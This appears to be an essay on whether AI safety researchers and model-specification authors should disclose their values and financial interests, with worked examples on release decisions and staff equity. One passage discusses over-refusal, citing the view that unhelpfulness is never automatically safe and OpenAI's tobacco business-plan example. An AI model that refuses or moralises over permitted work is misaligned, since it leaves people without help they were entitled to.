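# Disclosing researchers' values and interests in AI safety research and model specifications

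## What is disclosed and what trust means

Disclosure in research means telling readers what could have shaped the work, such as who paid for it, what the author owns, and what the author believes matters. Medical journals routinely ask authors to disclose financial interests. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, cite a survey in which 57% of core clinical journals also required authors to declare at least one non-financial interest. Disclosure matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable systems also publish much of the evidence that those systems are safe and write the rules for how the systems should behave.

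### Safety research and model specifications

AI safety research aims to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, and it covers technical controls, company procedures and government standards. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes it from AI alignment, the narrower technical problem of keeping a very capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values, even under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

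Much of this research consists of evaluations. Researchers send a model (the trained system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, score the replies, and report how often they were harmful. When the testers act as attackers, this is called red-teaming. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. Academics also run evaluations, as do outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

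A model specification is a public document in which a developer describes how its AI model should behave, including whose instructions take priority, what the model should refuse and how it should handle contested subjects. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of what the company's models do today. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and colleagues from research, product, legal, policy and communications give input. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), with the company's model Claude as the primary audience, and Anthropic uses the text in training.

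Readers of a safety paper trust its authors to have got their claims right. A model specification mostly records choices rather than claims that are true or false, so its readers trust the authors to have chosen with the public in mind, and the company to train its models accordingly.

Few readers can check either. Navaie points out that the most capable systems are kept confidential, and that a safety claim is especially hard to verify because it says the model will not do something dangerous, even when someone pushes it to. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person (the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%), but the result suggests that independent checking is uncommon.

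Published numbers are often too incomplete to help. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Her example is Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and flagged four, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful, which readers cannot calculate from the report.

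### Interests and values

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could unduly influence a judgment that other people rely on. This definition comes from a US Institute of Medicine committee, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, such as producing valid research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest. By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it actually influences anyone's judgment. The committee's rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, but the committee explicitly declines to call money more corrupting than ambition.

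A researcher who owns equity in an AI developer has a conflict of interest when she evaluates whether that developer's new model is safe to release, because a favourable result may raise the value of her shares. The conflict exists even if she reports every number honestly. An interest disclosure is a statement that tells readers about shares, funding, employment and similar ties. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, gave a very short one in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026): "I work at Anthropic but I am speaking only for myself". It names his employer but gives no details of his salary or any shares.

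A normative commitment is a view about what matters or what people ought to do, rather than about what is the case. A common one in discussions of AI risk is that human extinction would be so much worse than other harms that preventing even a small chance of it should come first. This differs from the forecast that AI might cause extinction, since a person can accept the forecast and still think that research on discrimination or fraud should get the next grant. Writers often combine the two in a single sentence. Navaie writes that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, while in alignment a 0.1% risk of failure "could hide an existential catastrophe". Whether that catastrophe is possible is a factual question, but his demand for far stricter evidence also depends on how heavily one weighs the possibility.

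A value disclosure states the moral, social or political commitments that shaped the work. Social scientists often make one in a positionality statement, a passage about the researchers' background and commitments in relation to their subject. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) include such a statement as a footnote in *Rigor in AI*. They list their disciplines, from computer systems to law and philosophy, and report their worry about "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative settings", which tells readers who work on hypothetical catastrophes roughly where they stand on such research.

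Bero and Grundy argue that interests of this second kind should not be called conflicts of interest. An investigator cannot shed her training or convictions the way she can sell her shares. The effect of money is also more predictable, since industry sponsorship tends to favour the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame may seek it on either side of a question. Sponsorship can also bias a whole literature, while one person's beliefs mostly affect the work that person is involved in. They add that personal commitments may be fundamental to good research, since somebody has to care about an idea long enough for others to test it.

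Not everyone accepts the distinction. *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case that Bero and Grundy themselves describe, was decided partly on this point. The judge thought the tobacco company's paid experts were less biased than the unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the research. The review *Understanding “interests”* (2025) reports that many writers in health journals regard political or religious beliefs as possible conflicts, while conceding that researchers have studied the effects of these beliefs less than those of money.

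In AI, the distinction works well for shares and for moral convictions, but badly for cases in between. A researcher can resign from a developer, but she may then lose access to the unreleased models her research needs. Moral and financial motives can also coincide. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's commercial success as central to its mission, so an employee who believes in the mission has a moral reason, on top of any financial one, to want the company to do well. Readers can also sometimes predict which way a belief will push once they know it. If an author has said that extinction outweighs everything else, they can guess that she will want a great deal of evidence before she calls a model safe.

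### Where values enter the technical work

Philosophers disagree about whether values belong in science, but some choices in AI evaluation are hard to make without them. One is what to measure. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them, while AdvBench has 520 prompts and measures harmful compliance. A team that reports only one of these chooses which kind of failure its readers learn about. Another choice is how to define "harmful". Kaur notes that a scorer who flags borderline answers will find a higher harm rate in the same model than one who doesn't.

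Researchers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of reasoning by comparison: a new model counts as safe because it matches its predecessors on safety benchmarks, or because it matches widely used rivals such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Both inferences rest on a judgment that the current level of risk is acceptable, which the benchmarks don't measure. Writers also disagree about who has the burden of proof. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, while Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. When there is little evidence, the choice between these positions can decide the outcome by itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that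 overly conservative evaluations also risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

Refusal rules in specifications involve the same trade-off, because any rule that stops a model from answering dangerous questions will also stop some harmless answers. Askell and colleagues hold that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risk of over-caution is as real to Anthropic as the risk of harm. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response helps, and the disapproved one first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. An author who gave more weight to deaths from smoking might have swapped the labels. OpenAI acknowledges that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions that intelligence alone cannot make.

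### The same result, safe and unsafe

Kaur's formulas can be applied to a case in which the verdict depends on how evaluators weigh errors. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100, which they call unsafe, or to 1 in 200, which they call acceptable. (Calling 1 in 200 acceptable is already a value judgment.) Before the test, they think the two rates are equally likely. They run 520 prompts, and the model gives no harmful answers.

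An unsafe model would get through each prompt cleanly with probability 0.99, an acceptable one with probability 0.995. Dividing the chance of a clean run under the first hypothesis by the chance under the second gives

(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.073

The odds that the model is unsafe therefore drop from even to about 0.073 to 1, a probability of roughly 7%. Anyone who began with even odds and accepts the set-up should agree on that figure. It doesn't settle whether to release the model, because releasing it has a 7% chance of putting an unsafe model into the world, while holding it back has a 93% chance of needlessly delaying a safe one.

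If a pointless delay causes a loss of 1 unit and releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is about 0.68 from releasing and about 0.93 from waiting, so the evaluators should release. If releasing an unsafe model instead causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from releasing rises to 6.8, and they should wait.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model, relative to a needless delay | Odds of "unsafe" must fall to | Clean prompts required | Verdict on 520 clean prompts |
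|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1 to 1 | 458 | Safe enough to release |
| 100 times | 0.01 to 1 | 915 | Not safe enough |

The verdict flips when the ratio passes about 14. Nothing in the test can tell the evaluators which side of 14 to be on.

Factual assumptions can also reverse the verdict. An evaluator who starts by thinking the unsafe hypothesis twice as likely as the safe one ends at odds of about 0.15 to 1 and refuses release even at a cost ratio of 10. So does an evaluator who notices that the prompts resemble each other. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each, a rough correction that Kaur describes reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. A reader who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell which of these assumptions produced it. Kaur would have laboratories publish the cost ratio and the starting odds next to the result,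 which would disclose a value as a number.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trusting a claim means relying on it without checking it. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the source is. The Institute of Medicine committee gave conflict-of-interest policies two purposes, protecting the integrity of professional judgment and sustaining public confidence in it, and it insisted that people need good reason for their confidence. A disclosure can serve one purpose without the other, since a frank, likeable statement of interests might raise confidence in a paper without making the paper any better.

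Neither more trust nor less is therefore always an improvement. Suppose that eight in ten safety claims of a certain kind hold up, and that one reader believes nearly all of them while another believes half. If a disclosure makes both readers more sceptical by the same amount, it moves the first closer to the truth and the second further away. An experiment that measured only the average drop in trust would not show that the disclosure helped one reader and misled the other.

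Evidence about disclosure has to answer three questions:

1. Do readers change their judgment?
2. Do they change it by the right amount?
3. Do authors change their conduct?

Readers may ignore a disclosure. They may also discount the claim, which means adjusting it for the suspected bias of its source. They may think less of the author for disclosing anything, which is called a transparency penalty, or think better of the author for seeming candid. Researchers can detect any of these reactions by asking people to rate a paper with and without the disclosure.

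Judging how much to discount a finding for bias is harder, because it requires knowing how large the bias was. In a laboratory, the experimenter can create a bias of known size, for instance by paying advisers to steer their clients. Outside the laboratory, readers have little evidence of how large a bias is. Bero and Grundy report that industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor even after allowing for differences in the quality of their methods, so readers cannot work out how much to discount the findings by reading the methods section carefully.

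Authors may respond to a disclosure rule by taking more care, or by giving up the tie so that they have nothing to declare. They may also behave worse. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel free to behave badly after doing something that seems good, such as disclosing a conflict. Bero and Grundy fear that institutions will treat disclosure as a licence to stop managing conflicts. In strategic exaggeration, an author deliberately overstates a claim because she expects her audience to discount it. If she expects readers to reduce her estimate by a third, she can inflate it by half, and they will arrive at the number she wanted them to believe.

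## Should researchers state their values?

Suppose an alignment researcher gives great weight to future generations. She publishes a report in which she estimates a 1% chance that a planned kind of AI system would cause human extinction, and she recommends a costly delay. Should she tell her readers how much weight she gives to future people? Scholars have argued for decades about whether researchers should state their values, mostly in work on race relations, chemicals and the climate, and their arguments also apply to her report.

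Her values can affect the recommendation even if everyone accepts the 1%. Measure losses in years of well-being for a population of today's size, and let r be the rate at which she discounts each year compared with the one before. Losing every future year then counts as losing 1/r years, so

expected loss = probability of extinction / r

A researcher discounts future lives at 0.1% a year, so she counts a life in the year 2500 as about 62% of a life today. At that rate, extinction would be a loss equivalent to 1,000 years, and a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 10 years. A reader who discounts at 3% counts a life in 2500 as less than a millionth of one today, and his expected loss from the same risk is only about 0.33 years. If a delay that would remove this risk would also lose the equivalent of 2 years, she should support it and he should oppose it. With these numbers, the delay is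 worthwhile only at discount rates below 0.5%.

Her values may also have affected the 1% figure. No experiment produces such a number, so she had to decide which scenarios to include, how far to trust tests on current models and which experts to believe. Those decisions may depend on whether she fears missing a catastrophe more than raising a false alarm.

### Myrdal's demand

The classic argument for stating values comes from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a study of the position of Black Americans. He knew of no research on the subject that was free of valuations, meaning judgments about what is good or desirable. He wrote that authors rarely stated their valuations as premises, and instead slipped them in through loaded terms or presented them as part of the data. Editors thought they could remove the bias by cutting a few phrases, but the author's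 valuations had shaped the work from its planning onwards. Myrdal also counted adding something favourable to "balance the picture" as a main type of bias. He thought the only remedy was to state the hidden valuations as explicit premises.

Myrdal wanted researchers to state value premises concrete enough to reason from, rather than make a general confession. The premises had to be consistent with each other, possible to achieve, and held by real people, preferably large groups or small groups with a lot of power. Since people disagree, a researcher should ideally work through several sets of premises and give a plan of action for each. Myrdal wrote that a researcher who can manage only one set should remember that another might change both the conclusions and the direction of the research.

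By this standard, "I care about the long term" is too vague. The researcher would have to state her discount rate of 0.1%, repeat the calculation at 3%, and say that the delay is worthwhile for anyone whose rate is below 0.5%.

Myrdal thought explicit premises would help readers, who could then criticise those premises. He also thought they would help authors, because bias enters through hidden valuations. The example shows the benefit to readers. The benefit to authors is a psychological prediction, which he supports with his experience of the literature rather than a test. A researcher can write down her discount rate and still read every ambiguous result her own way. Her recommendation would then be clearer, but her 1% figure would be as biased as before.

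### Standards of evidence

The modern version of the argument grew out of a dispute about endocrine disruptors, chemicals that can interfere with the hormonal system. In 2013, 18 journal editors attacked the European Commission's draft policy on these chemicals. They objected to its presumptions that harm in animals is relevant to humans unless someone shows otherwise, and that endocrine disruptors have no safe threshold dose. A group of 41 scientists replied that science and policy "must not be mixed".

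Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argue that nobody can avoid mixing science and values. A regulator who waits for human studies will raise fewer false alarms than one who acts on animal studies, but people may take in a chemical for years before a slow disease shows up. The choice depends on which mistake is worse, as it does when deciding whether to release an AI model. Elliott and Resnik think those who wanted to wait and those who wanted to act would have understood each other better if they had said how much evidence they wanted and why.

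Elliott and Resnik also argue that interests and values influence scientists without their noticing. Journalists found that 17 of the 18 editors had ties to regulated industries. One of them, Bas Blaauboer, called it "very stupid" to think that his ties had influenced his opinion. Elliott and Resnik point to psychological studies in which financial interests swayed people who knew about the danger of bias and were trying to be objective. Studies have also found that toxicologists in industry see lower risks from chemicals than those in universities, and that male toxicologists see lower risks than female toxicologists.

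Elliott and Resnik conclude that scientists should be as open as possible about their interests and values, publish their data, and describe the range of plausible interpretations, including how common each is among their colleagues. In a later paper, *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, Elliott writes that other people should ideally be able to understand how the results would have differed if the scientist had made important judgments differently.

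Alignment researchers face a question much like the one about animals, because they have to decide what a model's behaviour in an artificial test shows about its behaviour in ordinary use. On Elliott's ideal, the researcher would therefore disclose her discount rate, how heavily she relied on artificial tests, and what her estimate would have been if she had given those tests half the weight.

David Schwartz (2014), in *Policy and the Transparency of Values in Science*, objected that evidence stays the same whatever standard people apply to it. An anecdote is weak evidence even when there are good reasons to act on it. Elliott and Resnik agreed in their reply, *Transparency of Values in Science* (2014), but added that scientists' values also influence how they interpret and weigh the evidence.

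Their concession limits what disclosure can excuse. Concern for future people can be a good reason to act on a 1% chance of extinction, but not to call the chance 5%. If a researcher's concern raised her estimate, she made a mistake that disclosing the concern does not correct.

### Normative rigor

Olteanu and colleagues also want AI researchers to state their values, as part of what they call normative rigor. They think AI researchers equate rigor with the correct use of mathematical and computational methods, and they propose six facets of rigor instead. The normative facet covers the norms, values and beliefs that influence the work. They say researchers should make these explicit, for instance in a positionality statement, ensure that they are appropriate, and follow them properly.

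This goes further than Elliott and Resnik, since a paper can be open about its authors' values and still fail. One example is research on AI personas that stand in for human participants in studies. The idea appeals to people who value scale and efficiency, as many AI researchers do. But participation and representation also matter in user studies and social science, and making a persona more accurate does not let anybody participate. An author who said she valued efficiency would still have to answer that objection.

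In the same way, the researcher's critics could thank her for disclosing the 0.1% and then argue that it is the wrong rate. Olteanu and colleagues don't say who should decide which values are appropriate. They want to start a discussion rather than set criteria, which is reasonable for a position paper but gives a reviewer little guidance.

Their own positionality statement also shows how hard it is to write one that readers can use. They say they worry about speculative research, but readers can't tell from the statement whether that worry affected the definition of any of the six facets.

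### When readers cannot redo the calculation

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder, in *Democratic Values*, accepts that science involves values but doubts that disclosing them will earn the public's trust. He considers a result trustworthy to the extent that a non-expert can reasonably act on it. He thinks disclosing a value helps only if the non-expert can tell how it affected the result and how a different value would have changed it. This is sometimes possible. For example, if a scientist discloses that they count non-consensual kissing as sexual assault, a reader who considers it sexual misconduct instead can reclassify those cases.

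His main example is harder. In 1996 the Global Burden of Disease Study reported that psychiatric conditions cause almost 11% of the world's disease burden. The study discounted future losses of health and gave extra weight to the middle years of life. Together with its other methods, these choices raise the share of conditions, such as depression, that affect adults, disable more than they kill, and do their damage soon after they begin. Without the two choices, the psychiatric share drops from 10.5% to 5.6%.

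The study did nearly everything Elliott and Resnik could ask for. It acknowledged that both choices were value judgments, defended them, and published the figures without them. But it did not qualify its headline, other researchers repeated it, and Schroeder believes he was the first to point out how much it depended on those choices. This is only one study, but it suggests that readers can go many years without redoing a calculation, even when they have the means to do so.

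Researchers often could not state their values even if they tried. Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that made a real difference to one study. Ten choices with only two options each would produce 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the results. He argues that when readers cannot trace the effects of these choices, a disclosure is little more than a warning and gives them a reason to trust the work less.

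The extinction report has both kinds of problem. Any reader can put a new discount rate into the formula, but even there, values and facts are easy to confuse. Suppose humanity has a 0.4% chance each year of dying out for some other reason. In the formula, this acts like extra discounting. Extinction from AI would then lose about 200 years instead of 1,000, the expected loss would fall from 10 years to 2, and the delay would gain only about as much as it loses. A reader who knew only that the author cares about future generations would not guess that her recommendation depended on a forecast about asteroids and pandemics. The 1% is a worse problem because it combines so many judgments that she probably could not list them all.

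Defenders of transparency can reply that not every reader has to recalculate the result, because one specialist can do it and tell everyone else, as Schroeder did. Elliott treats transparency as a rule of thumb, to be combined with representative values and engagement with the people affected.

Schroeder admits one case where a reader can accept a scientist's conclusions without knowing how values affected them, which is when she knows that the scientist is competent and shares her values. But he doesn't want public trust to depend on shared values, because each side would consult its own scientists and be too quick to blame disagreements on values. He thinks most disagreements come from bad science. In AI safety, people who fear extinction could end up citing only researchers who fear it too, while everyone else dismisses those researchers' findings as a matter of taste.

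### Democratic values and people who cannot vote

Schroeder proposes instead that scientists base their headline results on the values of the public or its representatives. They could learn these from opinion surveys, referendums or deliberative exercises with citizens. He would remove illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and correct values that depend on false beliefs. Scientists could still choose their topics, and they could publish results based on their own values as a clearly labelled alternative analysis.

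The researcher could therefore study extinction because she cares about the future, but she would have to use the public's discount rate in her summary. If that rate were 3%, she would have to report in her headline that the delay isn't worthwhile and put her own conclusion in an appendix.

Schroeder considers readers who disagree with the majority. He imagines Sally, who is unusually afraid of health risks, and a study that finds a pesticide safe based on the public's tolerance for risk. He thinks Sally should accept this finding as a basis for government policy, because her values counted in the process and she was outvoted fairly, but that she can reasonably ignore it when she decides what to spray in her own garden. If she has time, she can look for an analysis by scientists as cautious as she is.

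Extinction is a matter for policy and nobody can opt out of it individually, so it seems to suit this proposal. But Schroeder's defence of majority rule assumes that the losers had a say, and future people have none. The researcher could object that letting the living vote on how much future lives count is exactly the injustice she is worried about. Schroeder also leaves open which population's values should count when a question crosses borders, as extinction does. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, he considers the related question of whether a scientist who consults the public may veto values that she finds morally unacceptable.

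Myrdal's rules deal with this case better. He did not think the premises had to be the majority's, so the researcher could present her results at 0.1% and 3% side by side, without making either the official answer. But a minister who wants one number will not get it. Schroeder's proposal would supply one, but only if scientists adopted and enforced it, and he concedes that the public has no reason to assume they follow it now.

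Despite the title of his paper, Schroeder says that his proposal is fully compatible with transparency and that there are independent reasons to want transparency. He objects to people expecting transparency to produce trust by itself.

### Openness and the public's picture of science

Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that the usual claims to the contrary are dangerous.

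Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, explains that John's argument starts from two assumptions laypeople make when they believe scientists. They assume that they should accept whatever meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Climate sceptics usually dispute the second assumption, using a false picture of how good science works. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, cites John's example that people may think dogmatism is always bad in a scientist, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to judge it.

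People with such a picture can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information. When private emails between climate scientists became public in 2009, phrases like "hide the decline" looked like evidence of fraud. Moore writes that on closer inspection the emails showed no fraud, but they gave outsiders a reason to reject sound research.

The same could happen to a researcher who states her values. Many people think that a good scientist doesn't care how her results turn out. To them, "I give great weight to future generations" sounds like an admission of bias, and they may reject a sound estimate because of it. John accepts that openness could give the public a better picture of science in the long run, but action on climate change is urgent and public trust is fragile in the meantime. He would sometimes allow scientists to "well-lead" their audience, which means getting people to believe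 something true by saying something less than honest, such as giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports.

Moore replies that well-leading works only in secret and on people who already trust the speaker. If the audience is suspicious and finds out, the experts are worse off than if they had been open. He also points out that laypeople usually rely on journalists, parliamentary inquiries and campaign groups to help them judge experts. During the AIDS crisis, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge what researchers considered good science, and Moore thinks such challenges can improve the research. A disclosure that would confuse most readers can still help a group like that.

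Figdor adds that John assumes people rank scientific institutions above their rivals. In practice, universities, companies, news media and advocacy groups compete to be believed, and people believe whichever one they rank highest. She concludes that sincerity, transparency and honesty remain virtues, at least in science journalism.

Part of John's worry reappears in newer work. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, so scientists could maximise trust by lying. It concludes that scientists and educators should instead correct the public's idealised view of science.

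John's argument is much weaker for AI risk than for climate change. Climate scientists have a broad consensus and established institutions for reporting it, so a layperson who doubts them is usually making a mistake. There is no basis for saying the same of a layperson who doubts one researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction. None of the alignment papers in Navaie's small sample cited an independent check of its main claim, which suggests that the institutions John relies on hardly exist yet in this field. Readers who become more doubtful after learning the researcher's values may be making a reasonable correction.

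### Judging the author instead of the argument

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman thought disclosure encourages bad reasoning. In a 1993 article, he called the concern with conflicts of interest a new McCarthyism in science and complained that it invites readers to judge the author rather than the argument. Dietrich, lead author of the journal editors' attack on the European Commission, said much the same when journalists asked about his group's ties to industry. Elliott and Resnik quote him as saying that the discussion "takes away the focus from the real issue".

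Elliott and Resnik's exchange with Schwartz supports Rothman. Schwartz wrote from a company called Innovative Science Solutions, and some readers might have ignored his letter because of that affiliation. Elliott and Resnik responded to his argument and agreed with him about the nature of evidence.

Rothman's advice works when readers can check the whole argument. Anyone can check that 1% divided by 0.1% is 10, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. But readers can't check most of what went into the 1%. They have to take the researcher's word for it, as a jury does with an expert witness, so facts about her reliability are evidence. It would be a fallacy to reject her formula because she worries about extinction, but readers can reasonably be less sure of her estimate for that reason.

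In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Jukka Savolainen and colleagues object specifically to positionality statements. They argue that an author's account of her own biases is unreliable because she writes it from the position that is supposed to bias her. They also argue that science reduces bias through collective criticism, which doesn't require knowing authors' biographies, and that telling readers to consult those biographies undermines the norm of judging research impartially.

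Elliott and Resnik themselves cite evidence that people underestimate how much their interests affect them, and it is unclear how an author could disclose a subconscious influence. They partly address this problem by asking scientists to state the values they are aware of and suggesting advisory bodies with members from different interest groups to bring out the rest.

The objection also matters more for some statements than for others. If a researcher writes "I discounted future years at 0.1%," readers can check that step of the calculation without knowing anything about her mind. "My concern for future generations did not influence my estimate" is a claim about her psychology, and a careful reader should give it very little weight because she could sincerely believe it and be wrong. If she writes that she cares deeply about future generations, she is probably right, but she may have no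 idea how that affected her estimate.

Collective criticism needs critics who know where to look. A colleague who knows about the researcher's concern can go straight to the judgments it would most easily distort, such as her choice of scenarios.

### What alignment papers leave unstated

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values". They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. They had assumed that such papers would define the term, so they decided to check only after a first reading.

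Most of the papers relied on preferences instead. Usually, people pick the better of two answers from a model, and developers train the model to give more answers like it. Smart and colleagues trace this approach to economics, where theorists infer what people want from what they choose. They object that the method can reduce complicated ideas, which vary between cultures, to a choice between two options.

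The sample exaggerates how common this approach is. One of the four starting papers has "human preferences" in its title and two others have "human feedback", so the papers that cite them will tend to take the same approach. The choice of starting papers doesn't explain the missing definitions, since an author who works with preferences could still say why she thinks they represent values.

Smart and colleagues focus mainly on the values that models should follow, while Myrdal focused on the values of the author. The two are connected because deciding what counts as a human value is itself a value judgment. Suppose the researcher measured the harm of extinction by asking people which of two futures they prefer. Future generations can't answer, so they would count only as far as living people care about them. Her choice of method would have settled the most important moral question in her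 report, perhaps without her noticing.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of fixing values in advance. They asked 12 people who use language models for research to keep a diary of model answers that did not fit the situation, then discussed the entries in workshops. The complaints ranged from unmet task requirements to unmet social expectations, and in discussing them participants identified values at risk, including research integrity and sustainability. The group was small, and the team recruited it through personal academic contacts. Still, if people often discover their values only when something violates them, a statement of values written before anyone has criticised the work will probably be incomplete.

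### What experiments could settle

Much of this dispute is factual. Elliott and Resnik recommend openness because they expect it to produce better science and more trust, while John opposes it because he expects it to backfire. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested these expectations by experiment. Researchers could also test Myrdal's prediction by asking some authors to write down their values before analysing ambiguous data, then comparing their results with those of authors who did not. They could also count how often anyone reruns a published result with different values. Schroeder's example suggests that this is rare, but it is only one example.

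Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves. Moore calls that fear unsubstantiated, but even if it had been correct, many people would still say the patients had a right to know, because it was their life.

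Readers of the extinction report have a similar claim. They would bear the burden of the delay, and some of them would oppose it if they knew that it depended on a discount rate of less than 0.5%. Keeping quiet about the rate might lead more of them to accept a correct estimate, but it would also keep them from making the decision themselves. John can grant all this and still deny that scientists have a basic duty of openness, since he thinks the harm from a wrongly rejected warning may matter more. Schroeder asks instead whose values may be used to decide for everyone. An experiment that found which discount rate the public prefers wouldn't show whether the living are entitled to choose one for people who have not been born.

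## Should conflicts of interest be disclosed or removed?

Researchers can either disclose a financial conflict of interest or remove it, for example by selling their shares, but they cannot simply give up a value such as concern for future generations. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how accounting firms audited companies such as Enron while also selling them consulting services, which an unfavourable audit could have put at risk. A disclosure rule would have let the firms keep both contracts as long as they told investors. Regulators later made firms separate auditing from consulting, although companies still hired and fired their own auditors.

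Disclosing a conflict is easier than removing it. The author writes a sentence, and her institution keeps her expertise, which matters in AI because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them. Disclosure also lets readers decide for themselves whether a tie bothers them. Loewenstein and colleagues criticize disclosure policies, but they think people deserve accurate information and call disclosure "inherently desirable". In theory, disclosure should also reduce the number of conflicts, because if readers discount biased advice, advisers who want people to listen to them have a reason to avoid conflicts.

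Loewenstein and colleagues think most people know too little about how conflicts change advice to discount it correctly. They observe that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure and that some require nothing else. Like Bero and Grundy, they warn that disclosure must not replace dealing with the conflict itself. Institutions have a reason to rely on disclosure alone, because leaving a conflict in place mostly harms readers, while removing it means higher salaries or lost staff for the institution.

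### What shares do to a safety verdict

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, including the staff who help decide whether a new model is safe to release. Suppose one of these employees holds $3 million in shares, and calling a model unsafe would delay its release and lower the share price by 10%. She would lose $300,000 by calling it unsafe.

Nobody knows how much owning shares distorts an evaluator's judgment, but made-up numbers can illustrate how much of the distortion disclosure could correct. Suppose half of all new models are unsafe. An evaluator without shares flags 95% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. With shares, she is more reluctant to flag a model, and the figures fall to 70% and 2%.

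| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models she calls unsafe | 95% | 70% |
| Safe models she calls unsafe | 10% | 2% |
| Chance a model is unsafe after she calls it unsafe | 90% | 97% |
| Chance a model is unsafe after she calls it safe | 5% | 23% |

With the same losses as in the earlier release decision (1 for a needless delay, 10 for releasing an unsafe model), a company that follows the verdicts of the evaluator without shares loses an average of 0.30 per model. If it follows the evaluator with shares and nobody corrects for her bias, it loses 1.51. Someone who knew exactly how biased she was would see that a 23% risk is too high and hold back every model, losing 0.50.

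Perfect disclosure would therefore prevent most of the damage, but not all of it, because her bias has destroyed information that no reader can recover. Actual disclosures prevent less, since an author who writes "I hold shares in the developer" doesn't know her own equivalents of the 70% and 2%.

Removing the conflict can fail too. If the only evaluator willing to work without equity caught 85% of unsafe models and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones, a model she called safe would still have a 15% chance of being unsafe. The company should again hold back every model, and the loss would again be 0.50. Whether removal is worth it depends on how much evaluator skill a company loses when it stops offering equity.

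### Joe Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a funder of AI safety research to help design Claude's character and constitution. In the public discussion that followed, a critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic thought that anyone evaluating Claude's constitution should first make sure they would not lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe.

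Carlsmith agreed that equity creates a conflict of interest for safety staff, and a greater one for a company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. A decision such as dropping out of the AI race could cost them a great deal. Equity could bias an employee's beliefs about safety, and it could give even an employee who sees the risk clearly a reason to prefer what is good for shareholders. He did not want his own decisions to increase the risk of human extinction for either reason. He thought refusing equity would help a lot, though an employee with only a salary might still avoid annoying the people who pay it. Refusing equity would also let outsiders see that this bias was absent, but he cared more about being unbiased than about appearing so.

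Against this, he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, and he guessed that many people in effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers) should be glad that some Anthropic employees had accepted equity, depending on how much they donated and to whom. He also said he wanted some of the money for himself, and mentioned security, freedom in later career choices, funding his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children.

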